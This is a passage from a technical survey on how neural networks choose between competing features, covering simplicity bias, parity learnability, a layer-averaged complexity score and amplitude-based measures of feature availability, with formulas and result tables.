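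Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied competing features. They define a feature's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. For a "linear" feature, negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so one cut separates them. For a "k-slab" feature, the two classes alternate across k intervals, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts.

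Their main artificial dataset had 50 input dimensions: one linear feature and 49 five-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test whether a network relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the examples so that it no longer carried information about the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features at once had no effect. The result was the same for plain, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a plain network trained on data with 249 slab features. When they removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the slab features and reached 100% accuracy.

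Networks also failed to use the complex features when these were more predictive than the linear one. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made 10% of the linear feature's values uninformative, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and combined it with seven-slab features that were always right. Plain networks of six sizes relied only on the linear feature and reached 94% to 95% accuracy on new data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. They reached 98% to 99.9% on the training data, so they had memorized most of the examples that the linear feature could not classify instead of using the slabs.

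Besides needing only one cut, a linear feature has the advantage of being correlated with the label, so the first steps of gradient descent already increase its weight. A symmetric slab feature has no such correlation, because the same class lies at both ends. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the weights on a linear feature become larger than those on a three-slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, while the three-slab weights hardly change from their starting values. This result might therefore reflect linear correlation rather than the number of pieces. The number of pieces is better tested on a dataset with one five-slab feature and many seven-slab features, none of them linear, and there the networks relied only on the five-slab feature.

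Later theoretical work treats simplicity as a property of the trained network rather than of the feature. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias as dependence on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and report it in models trained on Waterbirds. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that a few prominent units come to determine the output of two-layer networks, even when the classes are not linearly separable. Both definitions require a trained network, so they cannot be used to rank features before training.

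The number of pieces does not always predict which feature a network uses. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) presents a dataset that a single linear boundary could separate, yet the networks did not always rely on the linear feature alone. They relied on it alone when it lay along one of the few input directions to which their architecture made them most sensitive. Rotating a linear feature away from these directions makes it less available to these networks, even though it still has only one piece.

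### The smallest network that learns the feature

Counting pieces is impractical for photographs. Scimeca and colleagues instead use the number of parameters in the smallest network that can learn the feature. They took ResNet20, an image classifier, varied the width of its layers, and trained each version on one feature at a time until the error on the training images fell below 1%. The images came from the DSprites dataset and showed simple coloured objects of various shapes, sizes and orientations.

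They then trained full-sized networks on images in which several features agreed perfectly with the label, and tested them on images where the features conflicted. With three classes, chance accuracy is 33.3%.

| Feature | Parameters in the smallest network | Rank in ResNet20's reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Size | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 |

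The two orders are identical. Because the researchers measured size on each feature separately, the match counts as a prediction. A random guess would have a 1 in 24 chance of ordering four features correctly. The evidence is weaker for the other two architectures, a plain network and a vision Transformer, because both relied so heavily on colour that the other features stayed near chance. When colour was left out, size took its place.

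Scimeca and colleagues explain this order with the bound on P(f): if simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end at one of them. To test this, they trained a ResNet20 to follow a particular feature, added random noise to its weights, and trained it again on images where all the features agreed. Networks that had followed colour returned to it even after large amounts of noise. Networks that had followed shape, size or orientation switched to colour once there was enough noise, and orientation was the least stable. They also joined a colour-following and an orientation-following network by a path of weight settings that all classified the training images correctly. Networks along this path followed colour until close to the orientation end.

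These results suggest that colour solutions are far more abundant, but neither test measures volume directly, and a path is only a single line through a space with very many dimensions. Shape also came ahead of size in the disturbance test, but behind it in both columns of the table. Abundance therefore fits the large differences in reliance better than the small ones.

A parameter count is also a loose substitute for program length. It depends on the family of networks, and it combines the size needed to compute a feature with the size needed for gradient descent to find the right weights, which may be larger. Combining them is an advantage for some purposes. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* uses a small network to detect shortcuts, on the reasoning that a trivial solution to a hard problem is probably false.

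### Frequency and sensitivity

Another substitute is frequency, or how rapidly the feature changes as the input changes. Paren cites earlier work on images suggesting that networks learn low-frequency features first. Frequency has an exact meaning for features of binary inputs. If a feature's two values are written as +1 and −1, the feature is a weighted sum of parities, and a parity over k bits has frequency k. A feature equal to one input bit has frequency 1.

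The average frequency of a function, with each parity counted in proportion to its squared weight, equals the function's sensitivity:

I(f) = Σᵢ Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped) )

Sensitivity is the expected number of input bits that would each change the function's output if flipped alone. It is 1 for a function that returns a single input bit and k for a parity over k bits, the maximum for a function of k bits. For a random function of n bits, it averages n/2.

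### Parity, a short rule that is hard to learn

Parity features show how far these measures can diverge. If the input has 20 random bits and the feature is the parity of 10 of them, there are 184,756 possible choices of those 10, so specifying one takes log₂ 184,756 ≈ 17.5 bits. The rest of the program, which counts the chosen bits that are on and checks whether the total is odd, is short and the same for every choice. The simplest feature is a single input bit, which takes 4.3 bits to specify. Apart from the fixed parts of the two programs, the parity is only about 13 bits more complex. An arbitrary function of the same 10 bits would also need a list of 1,024 values.

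The parity is also quick to compute, so adding running time to the definition of complexity would make little difference. A small network with one hidden layer of 10 units can compute it. Each unit subtracts a different threshold, from 0 to 9, from the number of chosen bits that are on, and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. With 20 inputs, this network has 221 parameters.

Gradient descent nevertheless has trouble finding the rule, because a partly correct version predicts the label no better than guessing. A network that computes the parity of nine of the ten bits agrees with the label exactly half the time, as does a network that uses any other wrong subset. The loss therefore contains almost no information about which way to change the weights until the network has nearly the whole rule. Paren connects this difficulty to theoretical results on "statistical query" algorithms,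 which learn only from averages over many examples, much as gradient descent does. Such algorithms need exponentially many queries to learn the hardest parities.

Majority is a useful comparison with parity because their programs differ only in what they do with the count of bits that are on. In a majority of five bits, each bit agrees with the label 69% of the time, so gradient descent can find the five one by one. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained networks on both kinds of feature. Specifying which five of 20 input bits a majority uses takes 13.9 bits, while specifying which four a parity uses takes 12.2. But the networks learned the majority reliably from clean data, while success on the parity depended heavily on the random starting weights.

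Parity is hard to learn with gradient-based training, but not with every learning algorithm. Each labelled example gives a linear equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, for the unknown choice of bits. With 20 input bits and no errors in the labels, a few more than 20 random examples are almost always enough to find the rule by Gaussian elimination.

The computable substitutes give conflicting results for parity. The table applies four of them to functions of seven bits: Lempel-Ziv complexity, sensitivity, and two other measures that Valle Pérez and colleagues consider. One is the number of operations in the shortest formula that joins "and" clauses with "or", where the table counts each "and" and "or". The other is the entropy of the outputs, which depends only on how evenly they divide between 0 and 1.

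| Measure | First bit | Parity of all seven bits | Typical random function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 21 | 91 | about 150 |
| Operations in the shortest formula | 0 | 447 | fewer than 447 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 7 | about 3.5 |
| Entropy of the outputs | 1 | 1 | close to 1 |

Parity is simpler than a random function by Lempel-Ziv complexity, and the gap widens quickly as the number of bits grows. The list of values for the parity of 20 bits has over a million entries but splits into only 39 words, compared with more than 50,000 for a random list. Parity is the most complex function by formula length and sensitivity. Entropy does not distinguish between any of the three, although *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) finds that random networks favour functions whose outputs are mostly the same.

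Lempel-Ziv complexity can also overestimate how complex something is. Valle Pérez and colleagues warn that it would label the digits of π as highly complex, although a short program prints them. For parity, the measure correctly indicates that a short program exists, but the feature is still hard to learn. This is consistent with the bound on P(f), which allows a simple function to be rare.

### Parity size as a measure of availability

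Paren uses this difficulty to set availability directly. Each feature occupies d bits, and its value is the parity of a randomly chosen half of them. Increasing d makes the feature less available. The researcher separately chooses how often the training labels agree with the feature, so predictivity does not depend on d.

With 10,000 training steps, a plain multilayer network reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. It can therefore learn the parity of 10 bits out of 20, but it needs far more examples than the couple of dozen that elimination requires. The Transformer also learned 16-bit features from 8,000 examples, but did worse with more data. It failed on features of more than 10 bits when every batch contained new examples.

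The table shows the Transformer's accuracy on training and test examples for an 18-bit feature. In the last column, the number of steps grows with the amount of data, so that the network trains on each example about 320 times.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps (training / test) | Steps in proportion to data (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
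| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With few examples, the Transformer memorized the training data. With 80,000 examples, it had not begun to fit the training data after 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly with 100,000 steps. Both columns use the same number of steps for 8,000 examples, so the difference in that row reflects variation between runs.

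Paren then lowered the predictivity of a single feature to between 0.6 and 0.9. The plain network had trouble with this noise because it memorized the wrong labels. Extra data increased both the Transformer's advantage on noisy features and its disadvantage on complex ones. The contrast also appeared at very small scales. A plain network with about 2,000 parameters learned features of up to 18 bits from a continuous supply of new examples, while a Transformer with about 40,000 parameters struggled with 8 bits.

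When two features competed, the number of bits in each parity mattered mainly when training data were scarce. One feature had 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and the other had between 6 and 12 bits and a predictivity of up to 1. With at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network used the more predictive feature in every case, as long as the Transformer had proportionally more steps.

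A harder test combined five small features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one larger feature that was always right. Given 8,000 examples, both networks fitted nearly all the training data, but they generally failed to use the larger feature when it had 10 or more bits. When the small features had two bits each, this failure began at 14 bits. With a continuous supply of new examples, the plain network improved, while the Transformer often got worse and sometimes learned nothing. A simplicity bias can leave a network with no usable rule when the simple features are weak and memorization is impossible.

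### Transformers and noisy inputs

Peters and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs. During training, they flipped each input bit with probability p but computed the label from the original bits. They then tested on clean inputs whether the network had learned the original rule.

Transformers did well on parities and on majorities of an odd number of bits. On the majorities, the median Transformer was more accurate than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers tend to learn functions of low sensitivity, but they can still learn parity because no simpler function predicts it better than chance. If p is 0.1, the parity of four noisy bits still matches the label 70% of the time, and no other function of the noisy bits does better.

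The same calculation for a parity of 10 bits gives 55%. Input noise therefore makes a large parity lose more predictivity than a small one, so the effects of complexity and predictivity are hard to separate. Paren avoids this problem by disturbing the feature as a whole at a fixed rate.

Most functions are unlike parity. Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions that each depend on five to eight input bits, and the Transformers usually failed to learn them. Their predictions on noisy inputs were close to the best possible, but the function that predicts best from noisy inputs is usually not the original one. For random functions of many bits, the researchers show that its average sensitivity is

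(n/π) arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

Without noise, this equals n/2. With a p of 0.2, it is about 0.34n, so the noise makes a simpler function the better choice.

That could explain the failures without any preference for simplicity. To isolate the preference, Peters and colleagues constructed a "trap" by pairing a target function with a much less sensitive function that predicts the noisy data almost as well. The Transformers converged on the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded sensitivity, the Transformers learned the target, but only when the term's weight was within a narrow range. The LSTMs also failed to learn the target in the trap, but because they memorized the training data.

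The trap closely resembles the situation that a theory of availability should explain, in which two rules are almost equally predictive and a network learns the simpler one. Sensitivity describes that choice well for Transformers, but it does not describe the LSTMs' failure with the same data and rules.

### Choosing the machine to fit the network

Complexity can measure availability only if it is defined relative to an architecture. A single number for each rule cannot explain why a plain network learns a parity that a Transformer does not, or why rotating a linear feature makes it less available.

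A defender of Kolmogorov complexity can reply that the definition already allows for this. It leaves the reference machine open, so a researcher may choose one that resembles the network. The natural choice treats settings of the weights as programs. A function's complexity is then

K_network(f) = −log₂ P(f)

where P(f) is again the probability that random weights compute f. A function that half of all weight settings compute has a complexity of 1 bit, and one that a millionth of them compute has a complexity of about 20 bits. On this scale a parity can be complex for a Transformer and simpler for another network, and the difference from ordinary program length becomes part of the choice of machine. Valle Pérez and colleagues' bound has a similar form, since the architecture affects it only through the constants a and b.

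The reply is sound as a definition, but it loses much of what made the measure attractive. Researchers can no longer calculate complexity from the rule alone, and they can estimate P(f) only for common functions. A particular function with a complexity well above 33 bits will probably not appear in a sample of ten billion weight settings. The theorem that limits the effect of changing machines also does not apply, because it requires machines that can run any program, and a network of fixed size cannot.

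P(f) also describes the network before training. Mingard and colleagues argue that this is often enough, because gradient descent finds functions roughly in proportion to how many weight settings compute them. In Paren's experiments, however, the same Transformer with the same 80,000 examples showed no sign of learning an 18-bit parity after 10,000 steps but learned it in 100,000. A machine that accounted for this difference would have to include the training procedure and the number of steps.

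A researcher who is free to choose the machine could find one that reproduces any observed ranking of a few features, and the circularity problem would return. To avoid this, the researcher would have to choose the machine using one set of features and then predict how much the network relies on others.

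## Depth of computation a feature needs inside the network

Researchers can also define a feature's complexity relative to the network itself. The layers run in sequence, so a feature that becomes readable only near the output presumably takes more computation than one readable near the input. Making this precise requires a definition of information that depends on the decoder as well as the data.

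### What encryption does to a feature

A measure of a feature's complexity has to take account of what a decoder can compute. Suppose that half the images in a collection contain a dog, and that each image shows clearly whether it does. Each image then carries 1 bit of Shannon information about this feature. Now encrypt all the images with AES, a standard cipher, using the same secret key. Encryption is reversible, so each encrypted image still determines whether the original contained a dog, and the Shannon information is still 1 bit. But a classifier trained on the encrypted images would in practice do no better than guessing. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) uses encryption to make this point.

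They build on a definition by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. A researcher chooses a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes. Each decoder f receives either an input x or no input, written ∅, and assigns a probability to every possible value y of the feature. The family determines two entropies:

H_V(Y) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](y) for any f in V

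H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) for any f in V

These are the lowest losses that a decoder can reach without the input and with it. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

For a feature with two equally common values, the best decoder that doesn't see the input has a loss of 1 bit per label. If the best linear probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, the usable information for linear probes is 0.7 bits. Xu and colleagues also require that decoders be able to ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. Unlike description length, usable information does not depend on how many examples it takes to find the best decoder.

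If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon information. If V is restricted, computation can increase usable information, though not Shannon information. For a linear probe, the usable information about the XOR of two random bits rises from 0 to 1 bit once a layer adds a unit that makes the XOR linearly decodable. Decryption can also increase usable information.

The result depends heavily on the family. Fel and colleagues also give the example of an image with shuffled pixels. If the shuffle is the same for every image, a linear probe on the raw pixels loses nothing, because its weights can be put in the new order. Many features would be much harder to extract with a convolutional network, because its filters combine neighbouring pixels.

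### A score averaged over layers

Fel and colleagues measure the usable information about a feature at every layer and subtract the average from 1. If z is the feature's value, f_ℓ(x) the activations of layer ℓ, and n the number of layers, the complexity score is

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

A high score means the feature is complex. One sentence in the paper describes the scale in reverse, but the formula, appendix and results all support this reading.

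The features in their study are continuous, so each decoder predicts a bell curve for z. The centre of the curve is a weighted sum of the activations, and its variance is fixed at ½. With natural logarithms, the loss is then the squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best prediction is the average of z, and its squared error is Var(z). The best linear decoder reduces this to (1 − R²) Var(z). The difference is

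I_V = R² × Var(z)

For a feature with variance 1, the usable information at each layer is the R² of a linear probe. The table applies the score to four invented features of this kind in a 16-layer network.

| Feature | Sum of R² over the layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly readable at every layer | 16 | 0 |
| Readable only at the last layer | 1 | 0.94 |
| Perfectly readable from the ninth layer on | 8 | 0.5 |
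| R² of 0.5 at every layer | 8 | 0.5 |

A feature that appears halfway through the network can get the same score as one that is partly readable throughout. The score also depends on the scale of z. A feature with a variance of 0.5 that is perfectly readable at every layer would also score 0.5, so researchers should rescale features to the same variance before comparing them.

### Ten thousand features of an image classifier

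Fel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, after which it classified 78.9% of the validation images correctly. They did not choose the features in advance. Instead, they searched the network's penultimate layer for 10,000 directions, ten for each ImageNet class and about five times as many as the layer has units. Their method, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates each list of activations as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient zᵢ that cannot be negative:

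activations ≈ Σ zᵢdᵢ

The coefficient zᵢ is the value of feature i for that image. The researchers fitted the directions to 1.2 million training images at 49 positions each, or about 58 million lists of activations. When they replaced the activations with these approximations, more than 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same. They computed each feature's score from 20,000 validation images.

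The researchers sorted the features into 150 groups and examined 30 to see what the features responded to. The simple features included ones for grass, sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity responded to low-quality images, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex features included ones for ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

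*From Colors to Classes* (2025) reports a similar progression in several vision Transformers. The images that most strongly activated each unit showed mostly colours and patterns in early layers, and objects and places in the last. A separate measure of image complexity rose steadily through the layers of every model except DINOv2.

The design of ResNet-50 helps to explain how a simple feature can stay readable for so long. Each block adds the result of its own computation, g, to the activations it receives:

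f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ(f_ℓ(x))

The first term is a direct connection that carries earlier activations forward unchanged. Fel and colleagues compared both terms with the final feature values, using a standard measure of similarity between sets of activations. For the 100 simplest features, the direct connection carried nearly all the information after the third block, while the 100 most complex features developed gradually in both terms.

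### Learning time and importance

Complex features tended to appear later in training. Fel and colleagues took the features of the finished network and measured how well a linear probe could read each one from the penultimate layer at every earlier epoch. They defined a feature's "time to decode" as one minus its average usable information over epochs, and found a correlation of nearly 0.5 with the complexity score. The two measures therefore share only about a quarter of their variance, so one is a poor substitute for the other.

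To measure a feature's importance, they used the fact that the network computes its score for each class as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. With the approximation above, the class score is a weighted sum of the features, and a feature's importance is the average size of its contribution:

importance of feature i = average of |wᵢzᵢ|

After one epoch, a feature's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. After 90 epochs, the complex features were generally less important, but they still mattered as a group, since removing more and more of the most complex ones noticeably reduced the network's accuracy.

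How often a feature occurs could account for part of this relation. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1 and adds 2 to the class score when present. If it occurs in half the images, its importance is 1 and its variance is 0.25. If it occurs in 1% of them, its importance is 0.02 and its variance is about 0.01. Even if both versions are perfectly readable at every layer, their complexity scores are 0.75 and 0.99 unless the researcher rescales the features. Fel and colleagues expect variances near 1 because the network keeps its activations at a similar scale, but this does not guarantee it for rare features. Since the relation was absent after the first epoch, frequency is unlikely to explain all of it.

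The dictionary of features may also leave out some complex ones. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network with separate outputs for an easy feature (a single input bit) and a hard one (the parity of four other bits). The network learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature explained far more of the variance in the penultimate layer. Matrix factorization finds directions that reproduce the activations well, so it may miss a feature that accounts for little of their variance, even if the network uses it. In Fel and colleagues' study, the high agreement between predictions limits how much such omissions could matter overall.

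### Important features at earlier layers

Fel and colleagues also extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch. Average complexity rose quickly and then levelled off, but the complexity of the most important 1% fell as training went on. They compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into the layers closest to the input, and suggest that the network finds shorter computations for the features it uses most.

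The average could also have fallen because simple features replaced complex ones in the top 100, without any feature moving to an earlier layer. Fel and colleagues extracted the features anew each time, so the top 100 at the end of training may not be the same ones as earlier. They add that important features may simply occur more often, and that their results come from one network and one training schedule.

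*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) supports the idea that features can move. In vision Transformers trained on two datasets, features moved towards earlier layers most often in the first part of training, and the shift was about 2.5 layers where it was strongest. The timing was different in the ResNet-50, where important features became simpler after an initial rise in complexity, so the two studies may not describe the same process.

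### When late readability does not mean long computation

The score is meant to measure how much of a feature a decoder could recover with the best possible ℓ layers followed by a linear readout, but it uses the network's actual layers. These give the same result only if each layer is the best possible representation for linearly decoding that feature. Fel and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because training pushes a network to make its data linearly separable. The score overestimates complexity when the assumption fails, which they acknowledge clearly happens early in training.

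Alain and Bengio found that the error of linear probes for the labels a network trains on falls fairly steadily with depth. In a pretrained ResNet-50, probe error for ImageNet classes fell from 99% on the input to 94% after the first block and 31% after the last, with almost no reversals. But a layer has a limited number of units, so it cannot also be the best representation for every other feature.

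*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where the assumption fails. The networks received the proportions of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on each side. The task was to choose the side whose target matched the checkerboard's main colour. A network needs the main colour to find the side, but not afterwards. In a trained five-layer network, the last layer carried about 1 bit of usable information about the side and almost none about the colour.

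Finding the main colour takes one comparison, while finding the side requires combining that result with the positions of the targets. But an average over layers would rank the colour as more complex, because information about the colour declined with depth while information about the side was high in every layer. Kleinman and colleagues used a small nonlinear decoder, but a linear one also could not have recovered the missing colour from the last layer.

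A partial remedy is to score each layer by the highest usable information found at that layer or any earlier one, because a wide enough network could have copied the earlier activations forward. A feature would then not count as more complex merely because the network discarded it. Fel and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking all their features from the penultimate layer, but a researcher who chose a shortcut and a core feature in advance would face it.

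The average also depends on layers that contribute little. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained plain networks of different depths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Probes for the classes were nearly as accurate as the full network by about the fourth layer, regardless of how many layers followed. The later layers compressed the activations, and probes for classes from another dataset became less accurate in those layers.

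Suppose that a task feature is perfectly readable from the fourth layer on, and an irrelevant feature is perfectly readable only in the first four layers. In a network with 6 layers, the task feature scores 0.5 and the irrelevant one 0.33. In a network with 12 layers, the scores are 0.25 and 0.67, so the order reverses even though the early layers compute the same thing.

Other networks spread their computation across many layers. Masarczyk and colleagues' ResNet-34 needed 20 layers to reach 95% of its final accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 29 on a similar dataset with 100 classes. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) compared language models of different depths, found that layers at the same relative position correspond best, and concluded that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. In such models, extra depth might hardly change the score, but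 a feature would appear at a later layer than the minimum depth it needs.

### Training can make a useful feature simple

A low score in a trained network has two possible explanations. The network may have come to rely on the feature because it was simple, or training may have made the feature readable at early layers because it was useful. The fall in complexity among important features is consistent with both explanations. The score therefore has the circularity problem and cannot be used by itself as a forecast.

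Kleinman and colleagues also showed that training settings affect what remains readable. They trained a ResNet-18 to divide the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two arbitrary groups and measured the usable information about the original classes in its last layer. This information rose early in training, then fell after about epoch 100. It did not fall with batches of 256 images or more, or with an initial learning rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1. The same feature in the same architecture could therefore receive different scores depending on how the network was trained.

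Lampinen and colleagues' experiment shows that usefulness is not the whole explanation. Their two features were equally useful because each determined one output, but the network represented the easy one more strongly. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The experiment measured variance in one layer, not readability across layers, but it suggests that a feature's difficulty also affects how a network represents it.

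To hold usefulness constant, a researcher could train a separate network on each feature and compute the score in that network, much as Murali and colleagues did with prediction depth. The researcher could measure the required depth more directly by training networks of increasing depth on one feature and recording the shallowest one that learns it. Both methods score each feature before the features compete, but they require extra training.

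### The same score in an untrained network

Computing the score before any training would also avoid the circularity, but it would change what the score means. Training makes useful features easier to read from deeper layers. Random layers have no such tendency, and the assumption that each layer is the best representation for a linear decoder is false for an untrained network.

Some features would still be readable. Lampinen and colleagues found that a linear probe on the penultimate layer of an untrained network could identify their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy. A probe that was right 98% of the time and always gave its answer a probability of 0.98 would have a loss of 0.14 bits, leaving 0.86 bits of usable information. A parity over several bits would have almost no usable information at any layer, so its score would be close to 1. The same would be true of every other feature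 that random layers do not expose, whether a trained network needed two layers or twenty to compute it.

The untrained score is therefore an average of ordinary decodability over the layers. It can rank features by how well they survive random transformations, but it cannot show how much computation the remaining features need. Researchers could still test whether it predicts which features become important. They could take the values of Fel and colleagues' 10,000 features from the trained network, fit linear probes to predict them from the same network's activations before training, and compare each feature's score with its later importance. This test would leave out any feature that the network never learned.

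### A time limit instead of a number of layers

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* restricts the decoder's running time instead of its number of layers. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the labels Y, given the inputs X, within a time limit T, it selects the program P that minimizes

length of P + average of −log₂ P(Y | X)

Here X and Y stand for the whole dataset. The length of the selected program is the epiplexity of the labels, and the second term is their time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random. If Y contains the values of a single feature, epiplexity measures how much structure a time-limited decoder can learn about that feature.

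Epiplexity alone does not rank features by availability, because it is low both for very easy features and for ones too hard to learn. In one experiment, language models learned to predict a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 updates by a fixed rule. Under one rule, the loss quickly reached its minimum, and epiplexity was low. Under another, the loss never improved, and epiplexity was close to zero. Epiplexity was high only under a third rule, where the models kept improving slowly. A researcher would also need the time-bounded entropy to tell the easy rule from the one the models could not learn.

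The paper uses epiplexity mainly to compare whole datasets, such as text and images, and epiplexity also depends on the available compute. In another experiment with the third rule, epiplexity rose with more compute, then dropped abruptly. The researchers' explanation is that a model with enough compute could apply the simple rule one update at a time, while models with less had to learn a more complicated set of approximations.

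## Amplitude and pixel footprint of a feature in the input

A feature with a simple rule can still be hard to use if it has little effect on the input. Amplitude is the scale at which a feature enters the input, and pixel footprint is the share of an image's pixels that carry it. Researchers can set both before training, so they can see how a model's reliance on the feature changes when only its availability changes.

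### Two features at different scales

The artificial data that Hermann and colleagues use to define shortcut bias start from two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. The generator multiplies each number by an amplitude α and by a random direction w of length 1 in a 100-dimensional space, then adds the results:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

If α_s is 64 and α_c is 1, raising z_s by 1 moves the input 64 units, while raising z_c by 1 moves it 1 unit. Because the input contains nothing else, an ideal classifier could recover z_s and z_c exactly at any amplitude. Changing the amplitudes therefore doesn't change the predictivity of either feature.

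A short calculation shows what amplitude does during training. Let v be the list of weights that connect the input to one hidden unit. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and if we treat them as exactly so, the unit receives

v · x = u_s z_s + u_c z_c, where uᵢ = αᵢ (v · wᵢ)

The effective weights u_s and u_c determine how strongly the unit responds to each feature. Gradient descent changes v by −ηδx, where η is the learning rate and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's input. The effective weights then change by

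Δuᵢ = −η αᵢ² δ zᵢ

Amplitude affects both the initial size of a feature's effective weight and how fast that weight changes. If the shortcut's amplitude is 64 times that of the core feature, its effective weight typically starts out 64 times as large and, for equal values of z, changes 4,096 times as fast.

Hermann and colleagues vary only the ratio α_s/α_c, on the grounds that only relative amplitude matters. Doubling both amplitudes gives neither feature an advantage. It doubles both starting weights and quadruples both speeds, which has the same effect as starting the first layer with larger weights and training it at a higher learning rate.

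Copying a feature across input coordinates has the same effect as scaling it up. If k coordinates all contain the same number z, they form z times a vector of k ones, which has length √k, so the feature has amplitude √k. Four copies are therefore equivalent to one copy at twice the scale. Hermann and colleagues accordingly treat redundancy and magnitude as a single factor, which they call amplification.

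### Reliance at different amplitude ratios

In the main experiment, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the shortcut's predictivity ranged from just above 0.5 to 0.9. The two hidden numbers had a covariance of 0.6 within each class. With these settings, an optimal classifier would give the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85. It would ignore a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.78, because that shortcut would add no information beyond the core feature.

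The researchers trained plain networks with eight layers of 128 units on 3,200 examples, using a squared-error loss and ordinary mini-batch gradient descent. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks preferred the one with the larger amplitude. When the ratio of the shortcut's amplitude to the core feature's was high enough, they preferred the shortcut even if it was less predictive. The pattern was similar when the covariance was 0.4 or 0.8.

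Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias when the amplitude ratio was 64 and the shortcut predictivity was 0.85. When the ratio was 32 and the features were equally predictive, networks with either of two common nonlinear activation functions had a larger bias than linear networks of the same size.

Linear networks can compensate for a feature's amplitude. They compute a weighted sum of the inputs, and the weights that minimize squared error are larger for a feature with smaller amplitude. Rescaling a feature therefore does not change the best linear classifier's decisions. But gradient descent has to run long enough to reach the large weight, so stopping early or penalizing large weights could bias a linear network toward high-amplitude features too.

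Hermann and colleagues use a kernel analysis of very wide two-layer networks to prove that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. They also prove that networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) are more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplitude and μ, the number that sets its predictivity. The ReLU proof uses a quadratic approximation of the kernel and assumes very narrow clusters of examples. Lim and colleagues consider the narrow-cluster assumption risky because real clusters are often wide.

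### Nesting

The generator can also make a feature harder to recover, without first reducing its amplitude, by nesting it. Nesting passes the feature's 100 numbers through one or more random layers, each of which mixes them and applies a steep S-shaped function, tanh. These layers preserve the information, but a network has to undo them to read the feature.

Hermann and colleagues gave both features an amplitude of 0.1 and a tanh transformation, then nested only the core feature. Networks relied more on the shortcut, which took less computation to recover. This result concerns the complexity of the mapping from input to feature, and it comes from three runs per setting. The experiment also does not hold scale perfectly constant, because steep tanh layers push their outputs towards −1 and +1, so a nested feature may enter the final sum at a different scale.

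### Circles, squares and birds

To test the idea in images, Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random, non-overlapping positions in a 224 × 224 image. The circle's colour was the shortcut, and the square's colour was the core feature. Each shape initially covered 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and they enlarged the circle to as much as five times that area.

When both colours had a predictivity of 0.9, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18 grew with the size of the circle. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when the circle was less predictive. Both features are the colour of a simple shape, so a difference in the complexity of their rules is unlikely to explain the bias.

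Waterbirds is a harder case because birds and backgrounds differ in many ways besides size. Hermann and colleagues used outlines of the birds to alter the images, then trained new networks on the altered versions. Bird type had a predictivity of 0.99, and the researchers varied that of the background. They made three main changes:

- They scaled the bird from 5% to 95% of its maximum size, which also changed how much background was visible.
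- They divided the image into a 3 × 3 grid with the bird in the centre and blanked out between one and eight of the background squares.
- They converted the background to shades of grey.

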